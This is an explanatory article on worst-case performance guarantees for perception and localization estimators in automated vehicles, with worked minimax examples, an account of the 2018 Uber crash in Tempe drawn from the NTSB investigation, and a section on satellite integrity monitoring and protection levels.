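# Worst-case performance guarantees for estimators in autonomous driving

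## Average error, worst-case error and what a guarantee promises

An automated vehicle's software uses camera images, laser and radar returns, and satellite signals to infer where the vehicle is, what is around it and what other people will do next. Each inference comes from an estimator, a rule that turns sensor data into a value for something unknown. The value can be a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, or a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a pedestrian is present.

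Engineers can tune an estimator for low average error over ordinary driving, or to keep its error below a set limit in every situation in a stated set, including rare ones. A claim that the error stays below that limit throughout the set is a worst-case performance guarantee. The two aims often lead to different estimators. An estimator with an excellent average can be badly wrong about one kind of pedestrian every time if such pedestrians are rare enough to barely affect the average.

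An estimator's error depends on a parameter θ, such as the true position, the size of a satellite fault or the weather. The admissible set Θ contains all the values of θ for which the guarantee is claimed. For a vehicle in service, Θ should match the operating conditions the makers designed the system for, including roads, speeds, weather and lighting.

### From the sensors to the brakes

*Applications of Robust Statistics in Autonomous Driving* (Werner, 2025) describes the vehicle as repeatedly sensing, planning and acting. Four kinds of estimator provide inputs to this process.

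Localization estimates the vehicle's own position. Buildings block some satellite signals and reflect others, which reach the antenna by a longer path and distort the estimate. If the estimate puts the vehicle ten metres further from a stop line than it is, the vehicle will brake late.

State filtering merges a stream of measurements into a running estimate of position and speed, most often with a Kalman filter. Each new estimate builds on the one before, so an error can carry over into later estimates. If the filter underestimates how fast the car is closing on the one ahead, the planner leaves too little room.

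A detector identifies the objects in an image and draws a box around each. People label the training images, and Werner points out that one badly drawn box can distort the trained model much as a single outlier distorts a fitted line. If the detector misses an object, the planner has no information that would make it brake for that object.

Prediction means forecasting how other road users will move. A vehicle may detect everything around it correctly and still fail to brake for a cyclist because it predicted that the cyclist would wait.

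In the camera-based cruise control system in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), neural networks estimate the distance to the car ahead and the vehicle's offset from the lane centre, and both errors can grow in simulated rain and fog. The rest of the system uses conventional control engineering, which has well-developed methods for proving stability and safety. Those methods need a bound on the estimator's error, which the networks do not provide. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by modelling missed detections as a random switching process and measurement errors as continuous random noise, then designing a cruise controller to cope with both. Its conclusions hold to the extent that real errors behave like the modelled ones.

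The timing of an error matters as much as its size. In one experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), with heavy rain and a partly hidden object, the perception system's confidence score was about 0.05 when the vehicle reached its stopping distance of 25.55 m, while the required score was 0.75. A vehicle that waits for the required score before braking can no longer stop in time.

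A single error rate for the whole system hides differences between driving situations. Perception error often varies with the state of the vehicle (*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, 2025), and the harm from a given error varies too. The simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) use the same failure probability, one in a thousand, for different driving situations. At high speed, the failures reduce safety more on the open road than at intersections, while at low speed they reduce it more at intersections.

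### Loss and risk

A loss function L puts a number on how bad an estimate is. The usual choice is the squared error, which makes a miss of two metres four times as bad as a miss of one. Sensor noise varies from one measurement to the next, so the same true θ can produce a small loss now and a large one a moment later. The risk function R(θ) averages over that noise while θ stays fixed. With y for the measurement and θ̂(y) for the estimate,

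R(θ) = E[ L(θ̂(y), θ) ].

This is a curve, with one value for every situation, and there are two common ways to boil it down to one number. The average risk weights each situation by a prior π, the assumed frequency of each parameter value:

average risk = ∫ R(θ) π(θ) dθ.

The worst-case risk takes the highest point of the curve over the admissible set:

worst-case risk = max R(θ) over all θ in Θ.

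A Bayes estimator minimizes the average risk under a given prior, and a minimax estimator minimizes the worst-case risk. Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, describes the minimax problem as a game in which the designer fixes a rule and an adversary who knows the rule then picks the θ that maximizes its risk. The Bayes problem has no adversary, but its guarantee on average risk holds only if the designer's prior matches the actual distribution of situations.

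### Why training favours common situations

Most perception software today consists of neural networks, which developers commonly train by minimizing the mean loss over many examples. This amounts to choosing the average-risk criterion, even if the developers don't state that choice.

Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, work through the reason for networks that they train on simulated data. They draw parameter values θ₁, …, θ_N from a prior, generate a measurement yᵢ for each, and choose the network f that minimizes

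(1/N) Σ (f(yᵢ) − θᵢ)².

With enough examples, this sum comes close to the average risk under the prior that produced the θᵢ. The function with the lowest average risk is the conditional mean E[θ | y], the mean of θ among all cases that would produce the measurement y. A real network falls short of it mainly because its architecture may be unable to represent that function exactly and because it has seen only N examples. Rödder and colleagues split the network's risk into the Bayes risk, an approximation error and a generalization error, and give conditions under which the two errors vanish. Even ideal training therefore yields the rule with the lowest average risk for the frequencies in the training data, because the sum gives no special weight to the worst θ.

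In a vehicle, the prior is implicit in the recordings used for training. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a person walking across a motorway, and the expected squared error in such frames is 25 m². These frames contribute only 0.0025 m² to the average, so minimizing the average favours an estimator with this error if it reduces the contribution from ordinary frames by slightly more than that. Developers can add rare cases or give them more weight, which often helps, but they are still minimizing an average, under a different prior.

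### A pedestrian three metres from the usual place

A simple example shows how far average and worst-case error can diverge. Pedestrians on a certain street usually stand at the kerb. Let θ be a pedestrian's sideways offset from the kerb. The sensor reports y = θ + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance 1 m². The estimator is c·y, where c is a fixed factor. If c is below 1, the estimator pulls every reading towards the kerb.

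The error of this rule is c·noise − (1 − c)θ. Squaring it and averaging over the noise gives

R(θ) = c² + (1 − c)²θ².

The term c² is the error from noise that remains in the estimate. The other term is the systematic error from pulling the reading towards the usual position, and it grows with the square of the offset θ. In ordinary traffic θ² averages 0.25 m², so offsets are typically around half a metre. Occasionally someone stands 3 m out, in the path of the car, so the admissible set is all θ between −3 and 3 m.

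| Factor c | Average risk (m²) | Worst-case risk (m²) | Mean reported offset when θ = 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 5.80 | 0.6 m |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 2.50 | 1.5 m |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.7 m |
| 1 (raw reading) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 m |

The factor 0.2 gives the lowest average risk, and training would also find it here if the offsets and the noise were both normally distributed. On average, it places a person three metres out only 60 cm from the kerb. The factor 0.9 minimizes the worst-case risk. Eldar, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2005), in *Robust Mean-Squared Error Estimation in the Presence of Model Uncertainties*, prove the general result that if the unknown is at most M in size and the raw measurement has error variance γ₀, the linear rule with the lowest worst-case risk multiplies the raw measurement by M²/(M² + γ₀), which is 9/10 here. As M grows without limit, the factor tends to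 1 and the rule's output approaches the raw measurement.

The factor 0.9 also gives lower risk than the raw reading at every value in the admissible set. Its risk rises from 0.81 at the kerb to 0.90 at three metres, while the raw reading's risk is 1 throughout. Ben-Haim and Eldar (2004) show in *Unbounded Uncertainty Estimation* that for any bound on θ, however loose, some rule that shrinks the raw estimate has lower risk at every value the bound allows.

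Average risk is four times as high with the factor 0.9, which provides the guarantee, as with the factor 0.2, and on the road the increase would appear as needless braking. Suppose the noise is normal and the planner brakes whenever the reported offset exceeds 1.5 m. With the factor 0.9, it brakes on about one reading in twenty for a pedestrian standing still at the kerb, and on about nine in ten for a pedestrian three metres out. With the factor 0.2, it practically never brakes for either. The planner could offset the shrinkage by braking at a smaller reported offset, but whoever set that threshold would still have to choose between false alarms and missed pedestrians.

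### The least favorable prior and the charge of pessimism

Minimax estimation can also be described in terms of average risk. For any prior under which θ² averages m, the best factor is m/(m + 1), and the resulting average risk is also m/(m + 1). This risk is largest when m is 9 square metres, the most the admissible set allows, which happens only if every pedestrian stands three metres from the usual place. A prior that maximizes the best achievable average risk is called least favorable. The minimax factor of 0.9 is the best factor under the least favorable prior here.

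The imaginary street is the worst one only for rules of the form c·y. A more flexible rule could use the fact that only offsets of +3 and −3 occur there, and guess between them. The least favorable prior against unrestricted estimators therefore spreads the offsets out. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that plays the game between designer and adversary over many rounds and averages the resulting estimators. With normal noise of variance 1 and offsets up to 3, the averaged estimator had a worst-case risk of 0.799, and no estimator can get below 0.750. The linear rule's worst-case risk of 0.90 is thus 0.10 to 0.15 above the best possible.

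Critics object that worst-case guarantees protect against driving conditions that never occur. Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, note that many regard the minimax approach as overly pessimistic because it protects against every distribution in the admissible set, however implausible. Eldar and Merhav (2003), in *A Competitive Minimax Approach to Robust Estimation in Linear Models*, give this objection some numerical support. When they recovered a short random signal from noise, the minimax rule did worse than estimating the signal's statistics from the data and treating the estimate as true.

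There is a good answer to the critics, at least for driving. Majumdar proves that a rule that performs very well where the designer expects to operate must perform worse elsewhere. He multiplies the risk at each θ by a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the designer expects that value. Suppose no rule can push the largest weighted risk below some number β. Then any rule with risk below β wherever the weight is at least one half must have a risk above 2β at some less expected value. On a street, that value could correspond to a situation in which a person gets hurt.

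How much minimizing average error raises worst-case error depends a good deal on the prior's tails. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) studies networks that start from a probability distribution over their weights. It shows that the standard prior, with fixed scales, leads to rules that are not minimax even for the textbook problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The prior gives large values too little probability, so the rule shrinks them too much, as the factor 0.2 did in a simpler setting. Replacing the fixed scales with a suitable distribution over scales fixes this when the unknown mean has at least five components. A driving scene is far more complicated than a normal mean, but the result suggests that part of the conflict between average and worst-case error comes from careless priors and is avoidable.

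### Compromises between the two

Statisticians have proposed several criteria that lie between the average and the worst case, and the pedestrian example can show what each one buys.

Some situations are hard for every estimator, and a rule should not sacrifice performance everywhere else to do better in them. Eldar and Merhav therefore use minimax regret. They subtract from the risk the lowest risk that a linear rule could achieve if it knew the size of θ in advance, and minimize the largest difference. In the example, their formula gives c ≈ 0.68, with an average risk of 0.49 and a worst-case risk of 1.37. The excess over the informed rule is about 0.47 both at the kerb and at three metres. The factor 0.9 has an excess of 0.81 at the kerb, and the factor 0.2 has an excess of 4.90 at three metres.

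A designer may also know something about frequencies without knowing them exactly. Gamma-minimax estimation takes the set of all priors that fit the available knowledge and minimizes the largest average risk over that set. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) traces the approach to a 1951 proposal by Robbins. The result is the Bayes estimator if the set contains only one prior, and the minimax estimator if it contains every possible prior. If the designer of the street estimator knows only that θ² averages at most 1 m², the best factor is 0.5, and the average risk is at most 0.50 under every prior that meets this condition.

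Distributionally robust estimation builds such a set around a best guess, called the nominal distribution. Nguyen and colleagues include every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, or radius, of the nominal one. This distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The more the designer trusts the data, the smaller the radius they choose. In the example, a radius of zero gives the factor 0.2 again, a radius of 0.5 m gives 0.5, and a radius of 2.5 m gives 0.9. They also allow for doubt about the noise, which ordinary minimax estimation treats as known. They prove that when the nominal distributions are normal, a linear rule plus a constant is the best of all possible estimators.

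These last two methods protect against a wrong prior, but they still bound only an average. The factor 0.5 limits the average risk if offsets turn out larger than the recordings suggested, but the risk for a person standing three metres out is still 2.50. Minimax regret considers each θ separately, but it minimizes the maximum excess error relative to an informed rule, and the total error can be larger than that excess. None of these methods replaces a bound on the risk at each θ for a safety claim about every person in the road.

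### Three different promises

Documents about safe perception use "guarantee" for claims of quite different strength, and "robust" is no clearer. Werner finds "robust" applied to estimators that survive a share of corrupted training data, networks that withstand small malicious changes to their input, and sensors that happen to work in rain. It helps to ask which quantity is bounded, and over which cases. The rule with the factor 0.9 can illustrate three possible answers.

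**The expected error is below a ceiling at every admissible θ.** This is the minimax criterion, and for the example the ceiling is 0.90 m². This constrains single measurements only loosely. An estimator that is always 1 m off has an expected squared error of 1 m². So does one that is perfect 99 times in 100 and 10 m off the remaining time, but only the second ever gives the planner a 10 m error. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024) criticizes minimax risk in general because reducing a random loss to its expectation can throw away much of the information about its tail. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) also warns that the expectation may mask rare, large losses.

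**The error is below a ceiling with high probability at every admissible θ.** Here the designer picks a tolerated failure probability δ and looks for a threshold r such that

P( loss ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − δ for every θ in Θ.

Ma and colleagues call the best achievable threshold the minimax quantile. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) defines a closely related quantity, the smallest threshold for which some estimator has a worst-case failure probability of at most δ. With normal noise, the factor 0.9 keeps the pedestrian's position error below 2.44 m with 99% probability, wherever between −3 and 3 m the person stands. At ten independent readings a second, a 1% failure rate would mean one failure every ten seconds on average, so the guarantee's practical value in traffic depends on the size of δ and on whether failures cluster.

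**The error is below a ceiling for every noise value in a stated set.** This guarantee does not involve probability. If the noise never exceeds 2 m in either direction, the error of the rule c·y is at most 2c + 3(1 − c) metres, or 2.1 m for the factor 0.9. The raw reading has a lower bound, 2.0 m, although the factor 0.9 gave a smaller expected squared error at every θ. The best estimator therefore depends on the guarantee one wants. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) seeks this type of guarantee for real images, with a method that computes a certified estimate of a vehicle's position and orientation where ordinary localization supplies only a rough one.

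All three promises apply to each θ separately, so they are stronger in scope than a marginal guarantee, which holds only on average over all test situations.

None of these guarantees applies outside the admissible set. At an offset of 5 m, the factor 0.9 has a risk of 1.06, which exceeds both its guaranteed maximum and the risk of the raw reading. The guarantee can also fail when the offset stays the same. If heavy rain doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the risk at 3 m rises from 0.90 to 3.33, because the calculation assumed a variance of 1 m² and Θ did not include the weather. The arithmetic was correct in both cases, but it does not protect a pedestrian when its assumptions no longer hold.

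Choosing the set is therefore the difficult part of any guarantee, and data are of limited help. Ben-Haim and Eldar point out that past measurements mostly show typical values, while the bound has to describe extreme ones. They suggest that the designer instead specify the largest expected error the system can tolerate, then calculate the widest set for which some linear rule can stay within that limit. If the street estimator must keep its expected squared error below 0.90 m², it can cover offsets up to 3 m. If the limit is 0.50 m², it can cover offsets only up to 1 m. The designer would still have to observe the street to find out whether pedestrians there stay within a metre of the kerb.

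## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian the software did not expect

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

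### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. The timeline below comes from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was walking from the median towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling. She was about 107 m ahead of the car when it first detected her.

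| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, the laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
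| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it no longer possible; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
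| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car was slowing before the alarm because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because it was braking for Herzberg. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

### Starting over with every new label

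To forecast an object's path, Uber's software first labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The label usually determined a goal for the object, such as following the lane. The software then combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate possible paths.

Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the tracking history and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could project their measured movement forward, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

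Dropping the history matters because velocity has to be computed from positions at different times. If each position reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a velocity computed from two readings a tenth of a second apart has an error with a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s, close to walking speed. With readings a full second apart, this falls to 0.14 m/s. An estimator that keeps its history can therefore soon estimate a pedestrian's speed well, but restarting every few readings keeps the estimate noisy.

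After most label changes, Uber's software assumed that the object was stationary. The positions in the NTSB's report imply that Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.7 m/s. At that speed, assuming she was stationary gave a position error of about 4.2 m after 2.5 seconds, roughly the width of a lane.

Lost history explains only part of the failure. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, and it forecast that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane. The software assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles, and a fraction of a second of sideways movement was not enough to change the forecast. At 1.2 seconds it placed a bicycle in the car's own lane but still did not forecast a crossing, and by then it was too late to steer around her.

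### A prior that left out crossing

The NTSB describes fixed rules, not probabilities, but the rules acted much like a prior that gives crossing almost no weight. Bayes' rule shows how such a prior combines with lost history:

odds of crossing after the readings = odds before × how many times likelier the readings are if the object is crossing.

Suppose the designer sets the odds at 1 to 10,000 that a bicycle in a traffic lane is crossing it rather than riding along it, and each reading is ten times more likely if the bicycle is crossing. After five readings, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of crossing. If the label changes after every third reading and the estimator discards the earlier evidence each time, the odds never get better than 1 to 10. A designer can therefore give a rare situation a low prior and the estimator can still recognize it in time, provided that the prior is above zero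 and the estimator keeps the evidence.

Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. It allowed the car to drive itself on city streets at night at up to 45 mph, conditions in which people do cross between junctions. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber trained them on a closed course with motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers. Yet the software could not forecast such a crossing from the start. In the terms of a worst-case guarantee, the admissible set left out a movement that occurred within the car's operating conditions.

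### Holding back the brakes to avoid false alarms

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the one-second delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

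According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the lost second began. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up was a large part of the problem. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

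The late forecast contributed more to the crash. The car was still some 48 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, and a stop within the original limits takes about 42 m from this speed. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly then, it could have stopped the car without treating the situation as an emergency.

### Why recorded driving hid the fault

The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and Uber's records list no earlier collision between one of its self-driving cars and a pedestrian. This record is weak evidence about safety in rare situations. Even if every trip had used the same software without help from an operator, 50,000 trips without such a crash would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one crash in about 17,000 trips.

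The usual scores for perception software would not have revealed the problem either. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a common tracking score, which is one minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and mismatches) to real objects, both counted over all frames. If changing labels cause ten mismatches for one pedestrian in a recording with 100,000 object appearances, the score drops by 0.01 percentage points. Such scores also treat all errors equally, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, so a mismatch on a parked car counts as much as one on a person in the road.

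Volk and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a reason to score consistency over time and the vulnerability of road users. Their score includes a factor for dangerous missed objects, which falls to zero if a collision would probably kill someone. But the factor applies only to objects the system fails to detect, and Uber's system did detect Herzberg, so a safety score can give more weight to serious errors and still fail to reflect this one.

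Testing the whole driving system on ordinary recordings has a similar weakness. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that common datasets consist mostly of uneventful straight driving, in which a model can score well while largely ignoring other vehicles. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) tests seven planners on pairs of scenes, one original and one edited to contain a hazard. The best planner responded to the hazard as required in only 21% of cases. These are research systems, not commercial robotaxis, but the results suggest that good performance in ordinary scenes is still weak evidence of good performance in rare ones.

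### A requirement that would have exposed it

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the crash to motivate a requirement that a computer can check. The system must label every new object within one second and keep that label until the object disappears. The Tempe software violated this requirement 4.2 seconds before impact, when it changed the pedestrian's label from "other" to "vehicle". The check needs no record of what the object was, so Uber could have run it on any earlier drive.

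Stable labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, though. If the software had labeled Herzberg a vehicle throughout, it would have met the requirement from the first second and still forecast that she would follow the lane. The requirement is also strict. Hekmatnejad and colleagues find a violation in a widely used driving dataset, where a detector changes a cyclist's label to pedestrian within a few frames. They suggest that engineers could relax the rule to require four correct labels in every five frames.

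A bound on the velocity error addresses the mechanism more directly. Let v be the object's true velocity, v̂ the estimate, and c₁, …, cₜ the labels up to time t. The requirement is

|v̂ₜ − vₜ| ≤ ε for every sequence c₁, …, cₜ,

at every time from, say, half a second after first detection. The admissible set contains every possible sequence of labels, however unlikely, together with stated limits on the object's motion and the errors in its measured position. To test this, engineers can take a recording of anyone walking, replace the labels and see whether the estimated velocity changes. With four labels and ten readings there are about a million sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all. Uber's estimator would have failed as soon as a label changed, without anyone having to record a jaywalker.

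The simplest way to pass is to compute velocity from positions alone. This discards the label, which is useful when correct because bicycles and pedestrians move differently. The loss may be avoidable. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) reports better forecasts under labelling errors when the forecaster receives the probability of each label instead of only the most likely one, with no loss of overall accuracy. This improves average performance but does not bound the error for the worst sequence.

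Even with a bound on the velocity error, predicting what Herzberg might do next would require an assumption about how people can move. The bound would also not help if the detector stopped detecting her. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) found such a case in Apollo, another driving system, by searching simulated scenes for failures. Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were clear. By the time it detected the person again, it could not avoid the collision.

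### The operator, the disabled brakes and the company

The estimator's failure was one of several, but the NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show, and she looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

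Her inattention came partly from the system's good average performance. Research the NTSB reviewed shows that people get worse at noticing failures when automation rarely fails, and she had completed the route 73 times. Uber relied on her to handle the rare cases in which its software was weakest. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It recorded operators on camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

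Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its factory system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic, but in a physical reconstruction by the British testing organization Thatcham Research, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

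The NTSB traced the weak oversight and poor risk assessment to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed to the crash. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role*).

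The NTSB says that the danger from a developmental system's limitations depends on the redundancy around them. This is close to arguing that such a system is bound to have faults and that the real failure was the lack of safeguards. But safeguards make the estimator's quality less important only if they work independently of one another. In Tempe, Uber held back automatic braking because it expected the operator to intervene, so both safeguards failed when she was inattentive.

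### Uber's changes and the NTSB's recommendations

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Its revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It no longer held back emergency braking, and it could brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

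Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software and reported that the system recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the company had fixed the known failure, but it covers only one case. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the investigation's public docket, adds that the software contained other changes, so the replay cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

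Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than three times the distance to brake as one at 25 mph and must act on more distant, less certain detections. The false-alarm result therefore does not apply to the conditions in Tempe. Lowering the speed also greatly reduced the range of situations the software had to handle.

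The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require a risk-management plan from each company and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. None of the recommendations set a limit on perception or prediction error, and the NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of perception performance would be difficult to develop.

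## Localization: protection levels against satellite faults

Aviation authorities limit the error in an aircraft's estimate of its own position. A small average error is not enough, because when fog hides the runway the crew cannot see that the estimate is wrong. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the requirements that the International Civil Aviation Organization sets for each stage of flight. In a Category I approach, the automated system brings the aircraft down to 60 m and the pilot then decides whether to land. The vertical error must stay below 4 m 95% of the time, and the probability that it exceeds 10 m must be no more than 10⁻⁷ per approach. For a Category III landing, which is automatic all the way to the runway, the corresponding limits are 2.9 m, 5.3 m and 10⁻⁹, because the pilot has no time to catch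 a fault.

Satellite navigation made such bounds harder to establish. A satellite with a faulty clock can shift the computed position by many metres while everything on board looks normal. In the 1980s engineers developed receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which has the receiver check the satellites against one another. RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty and uses a single constellation, originally GPS. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) will use up to four constellations and allow for several faults at once. According to *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026), RAIM has guided hundreds of thousands of aircraft since the mid-1990s, while the ARAIM standards are still in draft.

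### Protection levels and alert limits

A receiver measures its distance to each satellite by timing a radio signal. It needs four satellites to solve for three coordinates and its own clock error. With a fifth, it can check whether the distances agree.

The protection level is an upper bound on the position error, and the receiver continually recomputes this bound from the satellites in view. The alert limit is the largest error the vehicle can tolerate, and designers set it in advance. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the system gives no alert. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the start of a fault and the warning.

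Papers differ on when a position error counts as too large. Nayak and Barth (2025), in *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, compare the error with the alert limit, while Blanch and colleagues compare it with the protection level. The second test is stricter, because a vehicle may rely on its position only while the protection level is below the alert limit.

Suppose a car on a freeway has a lateral alert limit of 0.57 m. If its protection level is 0.40 m, the car may use its position estimate. If the protection level is 0.80 m, the car may not use the estimate, even if the true error is 0.05 m, and the system loses availability. The dangerous case is a protection level of 0.40 m with a true error of 0.70 m and no alert. The planner then uses a position estimate whose error could put the car over the lane line.

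### Leaving out one satellite at a time

The standard way to compute a protection level in ARAIM is solution separation. For single faults it works as follows.

1. The receiver computes a position x̂₀ from all satellites in view.
2. For each satellite i, it computes another position x̂ᵢ without that satellite.
3. It takes each difference Δᵢ = x̂₀ − x̂ᵢ and raises an alarm if any difference is larger than a threshold Tᵢ. Designers set the thresholds so that ordinary noise rarely causes an alarm.
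4. If there is no alarm, it computes a protection level wide enough to cover any fault that the comparison could have missed.

Joerger, Langel and Pervan (2016), in *Integrity Risk Minimisation in RAIM Part 2*, give the argument for why this works at every fault size. Let ε₀ be the error of the full solution and εᵢ the error of the solution without satellite i. Then

ε₀ = εᵢ + Δᵢ.

If satellite i is the faulty one, εᵢ does not depend on the fault at all, because x̂ᵢ never used that satellite. If there was no alarm, Δᵢ is at most Tᵢ in size. Therefore

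|ε₀| ≤ |εᵢ| + Tᵢ,

and the size of the fault does not appear on the right-hand side. The receiver then finds the protection level PL that solves

P(|ε₀| > PL) · P(no fault) + Σ P(|εᵢ| + Tᵢ > PL) · P(fault in i) = permitted integrity risk − P(faults not monitored).

In a simplified example, five satellites each give an independent reading of one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the receiver averages them. The average has a standard deviation of 0.45 m, or 0.50 m with one satellite left out, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.22 m. If the designer accepts one false alarm in 100,000 checks, the threshold for this difference is 1.06 m. If each satellite is faulty with probability 10⁻⁵ and the permitted integrity risk is 10⁻⁷, the protection level is 2.6 m. Without faults, it would be 2.4 m. The error stays within 0.88 m for 95% of the time, so the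 protection level is about three times the usual accuracy figure.

| Fault in one satellite | Shift in the averaged position | Chance of no alarm | Chance of an error above 2.6 m and no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.4 m | 99.8% | 0.4 in a million |
| 6.6 m | 1.3 m | 13% | 230 in a million |
| 10 m | 2 m | 0.001% | 1 in a million |
| 20 m | 4 m | practically zero | practically zero |

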